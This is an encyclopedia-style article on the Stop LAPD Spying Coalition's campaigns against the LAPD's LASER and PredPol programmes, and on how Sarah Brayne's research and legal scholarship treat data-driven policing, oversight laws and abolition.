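# The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in Scholarship on Data-Driven Policing

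## The coalition and the police programmes it opposed

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is a community group in Skid Row, a poor district of downtown Los Angeles, that campaigns to abolish police surveillance. Much of its work concerns data-driven policing, the use of data to decide which people and places police watch, stop or patrol. In the late 2010s its main targets were two Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) programmes, Operation LASER and PredPol. LASER scored individuals by points and marked out zones for extra patrols. PredPol, a commercial product, forecast where property crime would happen, which is predictive policing in the narrow sense. The LAPD dropped LASER in 2019 and PredPol in 2020. The campaigns have been studied by sociologists, legal scholars and researchers in critical data studies, a field that examines how power shapes data and algorithms and how these affect the people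 they describe. The coalition has criticised academics in turn.

### Origins, aims and methods

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition formed in 2011 to fight Suspicious Activity Reporting (SAR), a national initiative dating from 2008. By the coalition's account, local police use SAR to keep secret intelligence files on people seen doing something harmless, such as taking photographs in public or asking a business when it opens. In Truthdig's *The Disastrous ‘War on Terror’ Has Come Home*, Jamie Garcia, one of the coalition's organisers, linked SAR to crime forecasting because, in her view, both presume guilt before anything has happened. In 2013 the coalition published *The People's Audit*, which it presented as a collection of the little that the public could learn about SAR, together with residents' opinions of it.

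The coalition is based at the Los Angeles Community Action Network (LA CAN), a Skid Row organisation, and meets in LA CAN's building on East 6th Street. It seeks to abolish police surveillance and policing itself, and does not accept regulation as a substitute. According to the Community Resource Hub's summary, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), the coalition's report on predictive policing, does not ask for more "transparency" or "oversight", because the coalition regards policing as violent by design.

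The coalition's methods are less unusual than its aim. It files public records requests, surveys residents, writes open letters, protests outside police headquarters and speaks at meetings of the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the LAPD. On one day in August 2026, according to the coalition's *Weekly Update 8/24* (2026), members confronted the commissioners about licence-plate readers and that evening taught newcomers how to file a records request. The coalition rejects oversight and wanted the predictive policing programmes ended whatever an audit found. Its petition to the board, *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol & Operation LASER Immediately!*, nevertheless demanded an audit by the Inspector General, as a source of evidence that would "expose the human rights violations".

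### How LASER and PredPol worked

LASER stood for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. Its designers, the LAPD and the consulting firm Justice & Security Strategies, compared it to laser surgery, saying police would remove violent offenders from a neighbourhood as a surgeon removes tumours. The most detailed public account is the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). Two federal grants, of $499,959 in 2009 and $400,000 in 2014, paid for most of the programme, and about $413,000 went to the firm. The LAPD started LASER in its Newton division in September 2011 and had extended it to 16 of its 21 divisions by 2018.

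One half of the programme dealt with people. Every day analysts read arrest reports, investigative reports and field interview cards, which officers fill in about people they stop and question. When a name came up in connection with violence or guns, the analyst did a "work-up", searching police databases through Palantir software and adding up the person's points under five criteria. The LAPD changed two of the criteria in 2017.

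| Criterion | Original scale | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 points | 5 points |
| Parole or probation | 5 points | 5 points |
| Guns | 5 points for any prior handgun arrest | 5 points for each incident involving a gun in the last two years |
| Violence | 5 points for any violent crime on the record | 5 points for each violent-crime arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality police contact" | 1 point each, last two years | 1 point each, last two years |

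Under the original scale, the first four criteria could add at most 20 points. Any points above 20 came from contacts with police, so among people who met all four criteria, the number of contacts alone determined the ranking. The 2017 version removed the 20-point limit by counting each violent arrest and each gun incident separately.

The twelve highest scorers in a division went on its list, with five to ten more in reserve. A division was supposed to have twelve names at all times, regardless of how many dangerous people lived there. An analyst prepared a Chronic Offender Bulletin for each person on the list, a notice to officers with the person's photograph, address, vehicles, arrest history and most recent police contacts. The checklist that governed the process, the Los Angeles Police Department's *Chronic Offenders* (2017), describes the people listed as "not suspects but persons of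 interest". The approved template warned officers that a bulletin alone gave no legal ground for a stop or an arrest. Officers could still send the person a letter, knock on the door, check for warrants and look for breaches of parole.

Accounts differ on what counted as a "quality police contact". Garcia said in CBS News' *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing* that every field interview card earned its subject a point. LAPD staff told the Office of the Inspector General that only cards describing an incident with a gun counted, but no document the department handed over defined the term. The database listed several people with between 20 and 45 contacts. Few people with 45 gun-related contacts would still be free, so some analysts probably did not follow the gun-only rule. This does not establish Garcia's claim that every card counted.

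The other half of LASER dealt with places. Analysts mapped gun-related and violent crime and drew boxes around the densest clusters. The divisional commander approved or altered these LASER zones, which stayed in force for at least nine months. There were 40 zones in December 2018. Officers were to spend time in the zones when they had no calls to answer, and the department called this time "dosage". Officers picked out "anchor points" within the zones, such as a shop, a park or a motel, that they thought attracted crime.

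PredPol's algorithm used ten years of records on the type, place, date and time of crimes to mark 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map where it calculated that the risk of crime was highest for the next twelve hours. It held no information about individuals. The Intercept (2018) explained that the underlying mathematics came from models of earthquake aftershocks. At the time of the 2019 audit, the LAPD used PredPol only for theft of vehicles and theft from vehicles.

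PredPol had some experimental support. In a trial in three Los Angeles divisions, summarised by the Office of the Inspector General, crime was almost twice as likely to occur in the algorithm's boxes as in boxes chosen by human analysts. Patrols in the algorithm's boxes reduced expected crime by 7.4 per cent, twice the reduction in the analysts' boxes. A second study of the trial found no significant difference between the two methods in the proportion of minority people among those arrested. This does not rule out a bias common to both methods, because the analysts worked from the department's own crime maps.

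### The 2018 report and the 2019 audit

The coalition requested LASER records in 2017 and 2018, and sued the LAPD early in 2018 after the department had largely ignored it. The October 2017 checklist was among the first documents to emerge, and the coalition passed it to The Appeal. The Appeal published *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir* on 8 May 2018, the same day the coalition released *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*.

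The report combined the documents with a survey of 300 residents and focus groups. According to The Intercept, 76 per cent of respondents said that police never stopped them, while 2 per cent reported being stopped 11 to 30 times a week or more. Two per cent of 300 is six people, which is weak evidence about a city of millions. One focus-group participant likened counting the police in their area to counting birds.

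The report's central argument is that LASER was a "racist feedback loop". Police stop people more often in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and the stops produce field interview cards. The cards add points, which put a person on a bulletin. Officers then go out to find that person, which produces another contact. The LAPD conceded part of this. Dennis Kato, a deputy chief, told The Intercept that people came off the list if police did not stop them, and added, "I don't think it's an ideal system." The argument applies less directly to PredPol, which the LAPD used to predict crimes such as car theft, because owners usually discover that a car is missing and patrol officers seldom do.

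In July 2018 the commissioners held a special meeting at which the coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California spoke. The LAPD suspended the Chronic Offender programme in August, and the commissioners ordered a review. Hamid Khan, a co-founder of the coalition, said anything short of dismantling the programmes would be "smoke and mirrors", Courthouse News reported.

The review by the Office of the Inspector General appeared on 12 March 2019 and mentions the coalition as a speaker at the July meeting. The office visited eight divisions and found that five chose some people on informal referrals and two did not use the points at all. The database held 637 people, of whom 234 were marked active and 112 had a score of zero. Only 255 had itemised scores. Although the programme's stated purpose was to find the most active violent offenders, 44 per cent of those 255 had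 no more than one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no gun-related arrest.

CBS News reported that Latinos and African Americans made up 84 per cent of the 233 active "chronic offenders" (one of the 234 active entries was a duplicate). The audit's figures were the same, at 53.2 per cent Latino and 30.9 per cent Black. The Inspector General's staff compared them with arrests for homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault between 2012 and 2018, of which 49 per cent were of Latinos and 34 per cent of Black people, and concluded that the two roughly matched. The coalition puts the Black share of the city's population at 9 per cent, which would make the Black share of the list more than three times as large. Neither comparison settles whether the programme passed on an existing bias. Arrests are themselves a product of policing, so the list could match them and still be biased.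 Rates of serious violence also differ between neighbourhoods, so bias is not the only possible reason for the mismatch with the population.

The audit gave the coalition less support on two other points. The petition said that police in LASER zones evicted families and served abatement notices. LAPD materials did list eviction as a possible tactic, but the 766 entries recorded for anchor points were mostly patrols and generally did not include evictions. The records also suggest that many people on the list had little contact with the police. In about 70 per cent of attempted compliance checks and similar visits, officers could not find the person. The auditors linked one complaint and one minor use of force to the person-based programme or other LASER activity. However, they warned that for about half of the database entries they could not tell whether LASER had prompted the activity, so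 the low numbers are weak evidence that the programme had little impact.

The LAPD also could not show that the programmes worked. Its research partner credited LASER with a fall in homicides in the Newton division from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, but in the 2018 data, violent crime fell by 5 per cent inside the LASER zones and 4 per cent outside them. Parked, unstaffed cars accounted for 51 per cent of the police time recorded in the zones, and three zones contained police facilities. For PredPol, two tracking systems gave totals of 3,877 and 901 hours for the same division in the same year, and 74 per cent of visits to its boxes lasted less than a minute.

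### Two endings and a dispute about the cause

LASER ended in April 2019. Chief Michel Moore told the commissioners in a memo that the LAPD would not use programmes that failed to produce results, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program* (2019). In remarks that ABC7 Los Angeles broadcast in *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations*, he also spoke of acting "in the face of its criticism" and of doubts about the programme's fairness. These remarks support the coalition's claim that public pressure mattered, although Moore also gave the audit's findings as a reason.

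The department kept PredPol for another year. In October 2019 the coalition gathered the signatures of 450 academics on a letter rejecting the thinking behind the algorithm. The same month it demanded that the commissioners annul a vote that, according to its *Abolish Carceral Technologies*, had the effect of "legitimizing" PredPol. The department stopped using the software on 15 April 2020, when Moore announced in a memo that the city's financial crisis and the pandemic had forced a freeze on new contracts. Khan rejected this explanation, telling BuzzFeed News, "This was clearly the community rising up."

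The two explanations, budget pressure and the campaign against PredPol, are compatible, and the evidence does not clearly separate them. The Next Web reported that Moore cited projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", yet a year earlier the LAPD was getting PredPol for free. His figure therefore seems to be the price of a future contract, which fits the memo's wording. Budget pressure explains the timing well. Organising alone had not been enough in October, when the case against PredPol was already public. But the campaign had helped bring about an audit that could find no measurable benefit, and a tool without demonstrated benefits is easy to cut when money runs short. The company behind PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

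### From LASER to licence-plate readers

In the month that PredPol ended, the LAPD published a guidebook for its successor, Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. The programme's stated aims were to build trust, reduce violent crime and help victims. In a letter to the commissioners that July, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2020) argued that LASER had returned under other names. It said that "offender-based programs" would again single out people with past convictions and that "micro geographic locations" were the old hot spots. The coalition also checked a federal study that the LAPD cited for the benefits of targeted supervision, and objected that it gave only reoffending rates and did not show whether police attention lowers them. It demanded an end to the new programme, to the Palantir contract and to all person-based and place-based targeting. The journalist Johana Bhuiyan reached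 a similar conclusion in *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry* (2021), whose headline adds that the new effort "shares many of their flaws".

By 2026 the coalition's main campaign was "Shut Down Flock", against Flock Safety, whose 138 pole-mounted cameras in Los Angeles recorded the plates, make and colour of passing vehicles. The LAPD's three-year contract with the company expired on 11 July. Three days later, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026), the commissioners adopted an Inspector General's report recommending no new plate-reader contracts until the city had gathered more public input. The LAPD defended the technology, crediting it with 337 recovered vehicles and 74 arrests in two months of 2025. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Opponents and privacy advocates react after LAPD ends its contract* (2026), Khan called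 Flock "a road map for mass deportation". The department replied that it had not used the cameras to assist federal immigration enforcement.

The coalition kept campaigning after the contract lapsed. Its notice for an August meeting, *DATA DRIVEN POLICING* (2026), warned that the LAPD would keep trying, "whether it's with Flock or other technologies". At that meeting it widened the campaign to real-time crime centres, which its *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026) describes as "spy hubs" that draw on plate-reader and other live data. By late September a plate-reader pilot with another supplier, Axon, had won approval, according to *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026). On 27 October the City Council voted 9 to 6 to veto the pilot, but it went ahead because a veto needed ten votes, Rainey reported in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader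 pilot program* (2026).

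## Sarah Brayne's study of the LAPD and the coalition's response

The sociologist Sarah Brayne studied data-driven policing from inside the LAPD while the coalition was gathering evidence about it from outside. She began her fieldwork in 2013 as a 27-year-old graduate student and later joined the University of Texas at Austin. Her first major publication on the subject was the article *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017), followed by her book, *Predict and Surveil*, in October 2020.

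### Research inside the department

For the article, Brayne spent two and a half years with the LAPD and neighbouring agencies, from March 2013 to August 2015 according to her research brief, *The Emergence of Big Data Policing*. She interviewed and observed 75 people, including patrol officers, detectives, civilian analysts and employees of technology companies, and returned to 31 of them between one and five times. She rode in patrol cars and a helicopter and sat with analysts while they ran searches. Police divisions adopted the new tools at different times, so she could visit some before and after the change. Fieldwork for the book continued until 2018, according to di Bella's *Book Review* for the London School of Economics.

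In *Bonus Episode 7* of the podcast Probable Causation (2021), Brayne described how she gained access to the LAPD. She approached a captain first, reasoning that permission from high in the hierarchy would carry down the ranks. She then asked for a ride-along, and when it ended she asked for the next person's address. For the first six weeks, she mostly had her emails ignored or her requests rejected. Officers were hostile to journalists, so she stressed that she was a student and that academics take years to publish. She kept all her interviewees anonymous.

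Most sociologists of criminal justice study the people whom police watch. Brayne studied the police instead. *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (The Intercept, 2021) quotes her saying she "very deliberately wanted to flip the lens". Her approach let her see rules and habits that no resident could observe, but the people on the LASER lists appear in her work largely as officers described them. Her research is therefore much stronger on how police made and used scores than on how people experienced being scored.

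### A score that raises itself

One officer told Brayne that field interview cards helped separate the highest scorers from the rest: "It's one point for every police contact." Asked why he stopped people with high scores, an officer gave the example of a man who jaywalked one day and failed to signal a turn the next. "So that's two points," he said. In the dispute over what LASER counted as a "quality police contact", these interviews support the coalition's broader reading over the gun-only rule, at least for the one South Bureau division whose scoring Brayne described.

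Brayne calls the result a feedback loop, as the coalition did a year later, because a stop raises a person's score and a higher score leads to more stops. For example, two men might each have 10 points, 5 for being on parole and 5 for a handgun arrest. One lives in a heavily patrolled area, where officers stop him twice for minor violations, raising his score to 12. The other commits the same violations, but no officer sees them, so his score stays at 10.

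The gap can widen. Suppose each man commits 20 minor violations a year, and police stop the first man for one in ten of them and the second for one in a hundred. The first can expect 2 new points a year and the second 0.2. If the first man's 12 points then put him on a Chronic Offender Bulletin, and officers start stopping him for one violation in five, he can expect 4 more points the following year. He would then have 16 points, although he behaved no differently from the other man.

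The example shows that the score partly measures police attention, which refutes the captain's claim to Brayne that the system was "just math". It does not show racial bias, since police might have patrolled the first man's area more heavily because of its residents' race, because of shootings, or both. It also does not show that the score predicted violence poorly, since people whom police stop often may also be more likely to commit it. Only comparing scores with later offences could test that. Brayne's evidence for the loop is the scoring rule and what officers said about it. She did not count stops before and after police added people to the list. She concludes cautiously that discrimination may arise unintentionally from the way police collect and analyse data.

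Some features of LASER would also have weakened the loop. Contacts expired after two years, so a score fell unless the stops continued. Each list had a fixed length, so extra points changed only who was on it. The 2019 audit showed that officers who went looking for listed people usually failed to find them. The inequality between divisions came mainly from where the programme ran. According to di Bella, the most affluent areas never used LASER, so nobody there could accumulate points.

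The racial make-up of the lists does not settle the question either, since it does not show how many people were listed because of repeated stops and how many because of arrests for violence. The reported figures also differ. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor who reviewed the book for Jotwell, cites Brayne's figure that 30 per cent of the listed people were Black, which is close to the audit's. In an essay for the LPE Project, *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, the coalition writes that "nearly half those targeted were Black". The two figures cannot both describe the same list, but the coalition may be counting a different group.

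Officers told Brayne that the department had adopted points partly as legal protection, since federal rules forbade targeting people by race. Stephen Galoob, a law professor, discusses the legal problem in *Nightmarish Implements*, his review of the book. He imagines a machine that takes evidence too weak to justify a stop and classifies the person as suspicious enough to stop. The police have learned nothing new, but he thinks a court would probably accept the classification. In his view, LASER's bulletins came close to this, despite the warning they carried.

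### People linked to a suspect

Brayne ranked five changes in police work by how far they departed from earlier practice. She ranked LASER's points and PredPol's forecasts lowest, as old methods expressed in numbers. She ranked highest the addition to police databases of people who had never had contact with the police, and the merging of police records with outside data such as toll payments, utility bills and repossession records. By this ranking, the two programmes that the coalition saw end were the least novel part of the system. Galoob notes, drawing on Brayne's book, that the LAPD kept using Palantir after LASER ended. The coalition's 2020 letter to the commissioners also demanded an end to the Palantir contract.

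Brayne uses the term "secondary surveillance network" for people whom police can track only because of their link to someone else. At her request, a Palantir employee made an anonymised copy of a real network diagram. A man with a high score was at the centre, and lines connected him to relatives, lovers, co-workers, cars, addresses and phone numbers. Officers could set an alert that told them when anyone in the network next came into contact with the police or another government agency. Field interview cards supplied names for such networks because they had space to list anyone with the person stopped. One detective could also see how often colleagues had searched for a name and took a high number as a sign of guilt.

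Licence-plate readers extended surveillance to still more people, since they photograph every passing car. The Intercept reported that police had put one outside a hospital emergency room to identify the people who dropped off the injured. When Brayne told a captain that police could now monitor people with no police contact, he disagreed and called plate readers an exception. She thought they showed where policing was heading. The coalition's later campaign against Flock suggests that she was right about the importance of plate readers.

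Brayne also recorded cases where the data helped police. After a series of copper-wire thefts, they searched for license plates that automatic readers had recorded near all three sites at the relevant times, and found the car. In a passage from her book that Slobogin quotes, Brayne calls such technology "plainly useful". These cases are evidence against the claim that data-driven policing never works, but not against abolitionists' objection to what police do with technology that works.

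### Officers who resisted tracking

On her first ride-along, Brayne saw an officer type his location into a laptop by hand. Every patrol car had a locator that could transmit its position every five seconds, but the locators stayed off because the police union objected. The department switched them on in one bureau in March 2015, after long negotiations. Some officers tore the antennae for voice-recording equipment off their cars, according to di Bella. They feared "function creep", the use of data for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting it.

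Residents had the same reason to worry about field interview cards, but they had no union to negotiate for them. Brayne said on Probable Causation that in the early years of her research, even people in heavily policed communities did not know that police were giving them risk scores. The contrast supports a view she shares with the coalition, that who escapes surveillance depends on power. Di Bella writes that Brayne saw no solidarity from officers towards the people they watched.

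### The coalition in the article and the book

The 2017 article does not mention the coalition, which was six years old by then and had published *The People's Audit* in the year Brayne's fieldwork began. Brayne probably left it out because her study was designed around interviews with police, officials and suppliers. But leaving out organised opposition may have affected her conclusions. The article ends by warning that a new technology, once established in an institution, "is difficult to scale back", but the LAPD dropped LASER less than two years later.

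In the book Brayne is less pessimistic. She writes that "direct social organizing and action", not technical faults in the scoring, ended the programme (p. 138, quoted by di Bella). Di Bella identifies the organisers as the coalition, which the quoted words do not name. In a text published by Black Agenda Report, the coalition also takes credit for ending the programme and for the country's first public hearings on data-driven policing. Brayne's contrast between organising and technical faults is too sharp, however. The coalition had pressed for an audit, which found faults in how the LAPD chose people and kept records, and the police chief gave those findings as a reason for ending LASER.

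Much of the discussion of the book leaves out the campaign. Brayne does not mention the coalition in her podcast interview. Neither Galoob, in his review, nor Alex Reshanov, in the university magazine feature *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing* (2020), mentions it, though both report that LASER ended.

### "But then what?"

The Intercept asked the coalition about Brayne's book. Jamie Garcia, the organiser who had criticised LASER's points, said it was "very helpful" to learn how much the LAPD was doing. "But then what?" she asked. She was tired of academics who treat surveillance as something to observe and evaluate, and said their findings go back to the "ivory tower" instead of directly to the community. Brayne replied that she hoped her work would be useful to many kinds of people. "Transparency is the first step towards accountability," she said, arguing that nobody can hold an organisation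 to account without knowing what it does.

The coalition went to court for the LAPD's records, which supports part of Brayne's claim. But publication alone changed little. Brayne's article described the scoring in 2017, and the LAPD did not suspend it until a year later, after the coalition had campaigned against it. Her book gives another example of transparency without accountability. Palantir's software could log how officers used it, but according to Slobogin, nobody Brayne spoke to could name an audit of that use. None of this refutes Brayne, since a "first step" need not be sufficient, but it does make Garcia's question a fair one.

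Garcia's complaint is partly right. Brayne's findings did reach journalists and lawyers outside the university. *LAPD Retreats From Predictive Policing for Now*, The Appeal's account of the department's change of course, drew on her article to explain the scoring. The US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) lists the article alongside the coalition's report in *Predictive Policing*. But reaching these professionals is not the same as bringing the findings directly to the people police were scoring. On the podcast, Brayne described checking her facts with officers during fieldwork but mentioned no similar step with residents.

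The slow pace of academic publishing had helped to reassure officers, but it also meant that the book appeared after both LASER and PredPol had ended. An earlier book might have been more useful to the campaign, although a captain might have refused access to a researcher who promised quick results.

Brayne and the coalition want the research to serve different purposes, so sharing it better would not have resolved their disagreement. Brayne said in the interview that there was not yet a "fully viable operational alternative to the police", and suggested investing in alternatives and using data to direct non-punitive help. The coalition argues in the journal *The Abolitionist* that reform has "renewed and strengthened" the machinery of policing. On that view, research that helps improve police technology could do harm even if residents were the first to read it.

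### Reviews of the recommendations

Reviewers mostly welcomed the book as a guide to reform. Galoob called its legal and policy proposals sensible, and Slobogin recommended the book as a "necessary starting place" for people who want to regulate modern policing. Brayne proposes that courts consider racial bias in data and that people be able to contest what private companies hold about them. Police would have to justify a new tool independently before using it widely. She would also judge departments less by arrests and more by how many serious crimes they solve and whether racial inequality falls. These proposals would let police keep using a tool once they had justified it, which the coalition would not accept.

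Di Bella also found many possible reforms in the book, but complained that Brayne avoids the question of how effective the tools are. He drew a different lesson from the end of LASER, that questionable practices "can be removed". This view is closer to the coalition's position than any recommendation Galoob lists.

In February 2021, Brayne described two projects that moved away from the subject of the campaign. In one, she would follow digital information into plea bargaining and sentencing, and in the other, she would compare predictive tools across institutions such as hospitals and schools.

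## Regulation or abolition in legal scholarship

The law professors who reviewed Brayne's book mostly assumed that better rules could make data-driven policing acceptable. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, who teaches law at American University and has written about predictive policing since 2012, came to think that ordinary rules would not be enough, but he also rejected abolition. The coalition accuses him and other legal academics of helping the police survive criticism.

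### From "blue data" to the tyrant test

Ferguson's *The Rise of Big Data Policing* (2017) uses the term "black data" for police data that the public cannot inspect, that carries racial bias and that existing law handles badly. In the Apolitical interview *Big data can help the public keep an eye on the police*, he said this described "pretty much all policing data at the moment". As remedies, he proposes "blue data" and "bright data". Blue data would track the police themselves, to reduce violence and improve training and accountability. Bright data would locate social problems and leave open whether police or some other service should respond.

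Ferguson's *The Rise of Big Data Policing* could not draw on the coalition's main report on predictive policing, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, which came out a year later. Hatrick (2019) objected in her review, *Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, The Rise of Big Data Policing*, that Ferguson "never considers abolition as an alternative", even though he traces American policing to slave patrols and calls its racism structural. Her review does not mention the coalition.

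Four years later, *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (Ferguson, 2021) devoted a whole part to abolition. The article describes four "lenses", which differ in what people assume about the police before they look at any particular tool. People using different lenses could therefore judge the same new licence-plate reader differently.

| Lens | Starting assumption | What follows for the plate reader |
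|---|---|---|
| Trust | Police will use it for public safety | The department buys it and writes its own rules |
| Trap | Police will use it against people with little power | Police may not have it |
| Technocratic | It is dangerous if nobody regulates it | Officials outside the department approve it, with a use policy and audits |
| Tyrant | Whoever holds the power will abuse it | Police may have it only if outside bodies can stop them and residents have rights they can enforce |

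Los Angeles is one of his two examples of the trust lens, because the LAPD adopted PredPol, LASER and Palantir without significant limits from legislators or courts. He cites the coalition's 2018 report as evidence that advocates had complained. The tyrant lens is his own proposal, modeled on the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. He concedes that the amendment has failed to restrain government in modern practice, but he borrows its design, which is based on distrust of the executive and spreads power among legislatures, courts, local bodies and individuals.

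In the part on the trap lens, Ferguson presents the coalition as one of three sources of abolitionist theory, alongside the sociologist Ruha Benjamin and legal scholars such as Amna Akbar who build theory from protest movements. He calls the coalition's case "no less compelling but far less academic" than Benjamin's, quotes Khan and the group's June 2020 statement at length, and judges abolition "intellectually consistent".

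Ferguson also gives the coalition slightly too much credit. He says it forced the LAPD to conduct the audit that exposed LASER's flaws and ended PredPol's contract. The Inspector General's office conducted the audit, as The Intercept correctly reports, and Ferguson's own footnote cites a letter from Khan to the Inspector General. The LAPD dropped PredPol a year after the audit, and the police chief gave the budget as his reason.

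### Ferguson's objections to abolition

Ferguson thinks a complete ban on policing is politically out of reach for now, because the alternatives that abolitionists want do not yet exist at scale. In its statement, the coalition replies, "Abolition is politically inexpedient only if legal reformers succeed in making it so." This attributes a great deal of influence to legal reformers, who may well have weakened the demand for abolition but are hardly the only reason that cities lack other ways of dealing with violence.

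Ferguson next objects that it is hard to draw the line on what to ban. If police keep some role, even if only to investigate violent crime, they will record the crimes that people report, and anyone who wants to ban prediction has to explain why an analyst may not look for patterns in those records. He puts the burden on police to show that a tool is necessary and harmless, but he thinks any answer short of "never" leads back to rules and policies. He adds that policing without data was already bad enough to produce calls for abolition.

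This works well against people who would ban the software and keep the police. The coalition does not want to keep the police, but it still needs a position for the years before abolition, and it has part of one. Its statement calls for bans on police surveillance "of faces, of association, of movement, of expression, of youth". These bans are defined by what police watch rather than by the conditions under which they may watch it, so setting limits need not lead to an approval process. But the categories are very broad. A ban on surveillance of movement would cover both a plate reader and a detective following a murder suspect, and somebody would have to decide whether it should.

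Ferguson is most specific about PredPol, and he separates two charges of racism against it. The first is that all American policing discriminates, so predictive policing does too. He accepts this, but says it is an argument against policing as a whole, and ending the contract did not reduce patrols. The second is that PredPol was trained on racially skewed arrests, especially for drugs. In Los Angeles it never used data on arrests or drug crimes. It used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims tend to make for insurance reasons regardless of what the police do. The second charge spread after Kristian Lum and William Isaac published a 2016 study of what such an algorithm would do with drug-crime records in Oakland. Many people who cited the study overlooked that its model was hypothetical.

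Ferguson is right about the inputs, but he does not show that the coalition got them wrong. He cites a 2016 coalition statement for the general claim that predictive policing discriminates, and news articles by other people for the claim about arrests. He reports in a footnote that the coalition later studied PredPol's hotspots around Skid Row, found them at the district's edges, and concluded that the feedback-loop theory did not explain them. Ferguson treats this as a change of argument, but it also shows that the coalition checked a popular theory against a map and published a result that did not fit. He attributes the "rhetorical overreach" he criticizes to "those who are not trying to ban both policing and predictive policing", which does not describe the coalition, because it is trying to ban both.

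PredPol's founders reported that its software roughly reproduced the racial disparities of existing policing, and Ferguson thinks that a failure to improve on them is "reason enough not to use it".

His last objection concerns what the campaign won. The LAPD's strategic plan for 2019 to 2021 still used past crime data to direct patrols, and the department's budget rose. The department had dropped PredPol by its own decision and could sign the next contract the same way. The coalition had made a similar complaint in its July 2020 letter, where it said that LASER had come back under other names. Ferguson and the coalition agree on what happened but draw opposite lessons from it. He wants outside bodies with the legal power to refuse such programs, while the coalition wants no official process that could approve them.

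### The case against "surveillance bureaucracy"

Surveillance oversight laws are the process the coalition has fought longest. The best-known model, Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), comes from a campaign led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and more than 20 jurisdictions have adopted some version. It requires local legislators' approval before police acquire a technology, as well as impact reports, use policies, annual audits and public hearings. Ferguson calls CCOPS the most successful technocratic response so far and discloses that he has advocated it, though he thinks the technocratic approach as a whole does not check the police enough. New York City's POST Act, of June 2020, requires less. The police department writes its own policies, posts them for 45 days of public comment, and need only "consider" the comments.

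The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020) condemns both kinds of law as "surveillance bureaucracy". The coalition had been at odds with the ACLU since February 2015, when it published an analysis opposing the ACLU of California's proposals. Later that year it obtained emails in which the ACLU's local director of police practices sent a draft law to an LAPD deputy chief and invited his concerns. The coalition says community groups heard about the proposal only when the ACLU wanted them to sign on. In 2017 the coalition and its allies forced the withdrawal of a Los Angeles ordinance, then campaigned against a state bill, SB 1186.

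The coalition takes credit for defeating SB 1186, which would have required sheriffs to get approval from their county boards before acquiring surveillance technology. According to *California County Oversight of Use Policies For Surveillance Technology*, law enforcement groups also opposed the bill, arguing that state law forbids county boards to obstruct a sheriff's investigations. It is therefore hard to say whose opposition led to the bill's defeat. The law enforcement opposition also raises doubts about the view that such laws mainly serve the police, although police might dislike a law that inconveniences them and still benefit from it later.

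The statement attributes five premises to surveillance bureaucracy and rejects them all. Much of the evidence for testing these premises comes from Vincent Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, a draft of an article published in 2023. Southerland, a law professor at New York University, examined how CCOPS-style laws worked in Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco.

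The idea that police can audit and govern themselves describes the POST Act well, but it describes CCOPS less well because elected councils decide. The coalition replies that a public vote makes things worse, since police can then claim that the community approved. A plate reader that was only a police decision before the vote now has a hearing and a majority behind it, which police can cite to residents who object. But a council can also deny police legitimacy by voting no, so the argument depends on how often councils refuse.

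Local oversight bodies have so far seldom rejected police technologies. By September 2021, Seattle's council had approved eight and rejected none, and Berkeley's review commission had approved all four that came before it. This is good evidence for the coalition's position, with two reservations. Most of these tools were already in use, and Southerland notes that a council may find it easier to approve an existing tool than to stop a new one. Police may also avoid proposing tools they expect a council to refuse, which a count of votes would not show.

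The coalition rejects the argument that transparency will help because police violence is hidden, answering that the violence is in plain view of the people who suffer it. Those people can see a stop, but they could not see the points that prompted it, and the coalition had to sue for the LASER records that it then used so effectively. An oversight law might have produced some of those records sooner. It might also have produced nothing without a lawsuit, as in Oakland, where police defied the law's reporting requirements and opponents had to sue under it.

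The coalition's criticism holds up well against the premise that officials will represent the people most harmed. Seattle set up a working group to advise its council, but one member, Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington, told Southerland that the council often did not take the group's advice. An average of nine members of the public commented on each technology. Black residents made up 11 per cent of commenters, or about one person per technology, and 7 per cent of the city's population. Hispanic residents made up 1 per cent of commenters and 7 per cent of the population. The city's own review found that the process mainly reached white people in neighbourhoods not identified as at risk of too much surveillance. However, elected councils in San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Boston did listen to opponents of facial recognition and banned it.

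The coalition expects police to respond to new rules by spending more money on compliance and carrying on, not by policing less. Its essay for the LPE Project describes how Brian Hofer, who runs the reform group Secure Justice, proposed a model oversight law to the LAPD. Emails that the coalition obtained showed that he had told police, in a private presentation, that under this model "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected". According to the essay, two months after a later presentation by Hofer, the department included his proposals in a request for $213 million in extra funding. The request alone does not show that the department received the money, and rules do sometimes restrain police. Seattle, for example, limited access to its plate-reader data to specific criminal investigations, although it kept the data for 90 days instead of the 45 that the working group had asked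 for.

The coalition disputes the assumption that communities accept surveillance if the procedure is right. It says it knows from daily organising that its people do not want to be watched, "either illegally or legally". That is probably true of the people it organises, but other residents disagree. Some of the comments in Seattle asked for more cameras to enforce bicycle lanes and make parks safer. The legal scholar Bennett Capers, whose work Southerland discusses, argues that surveillance technology could help neighbourhoods where police solve too few crimes.

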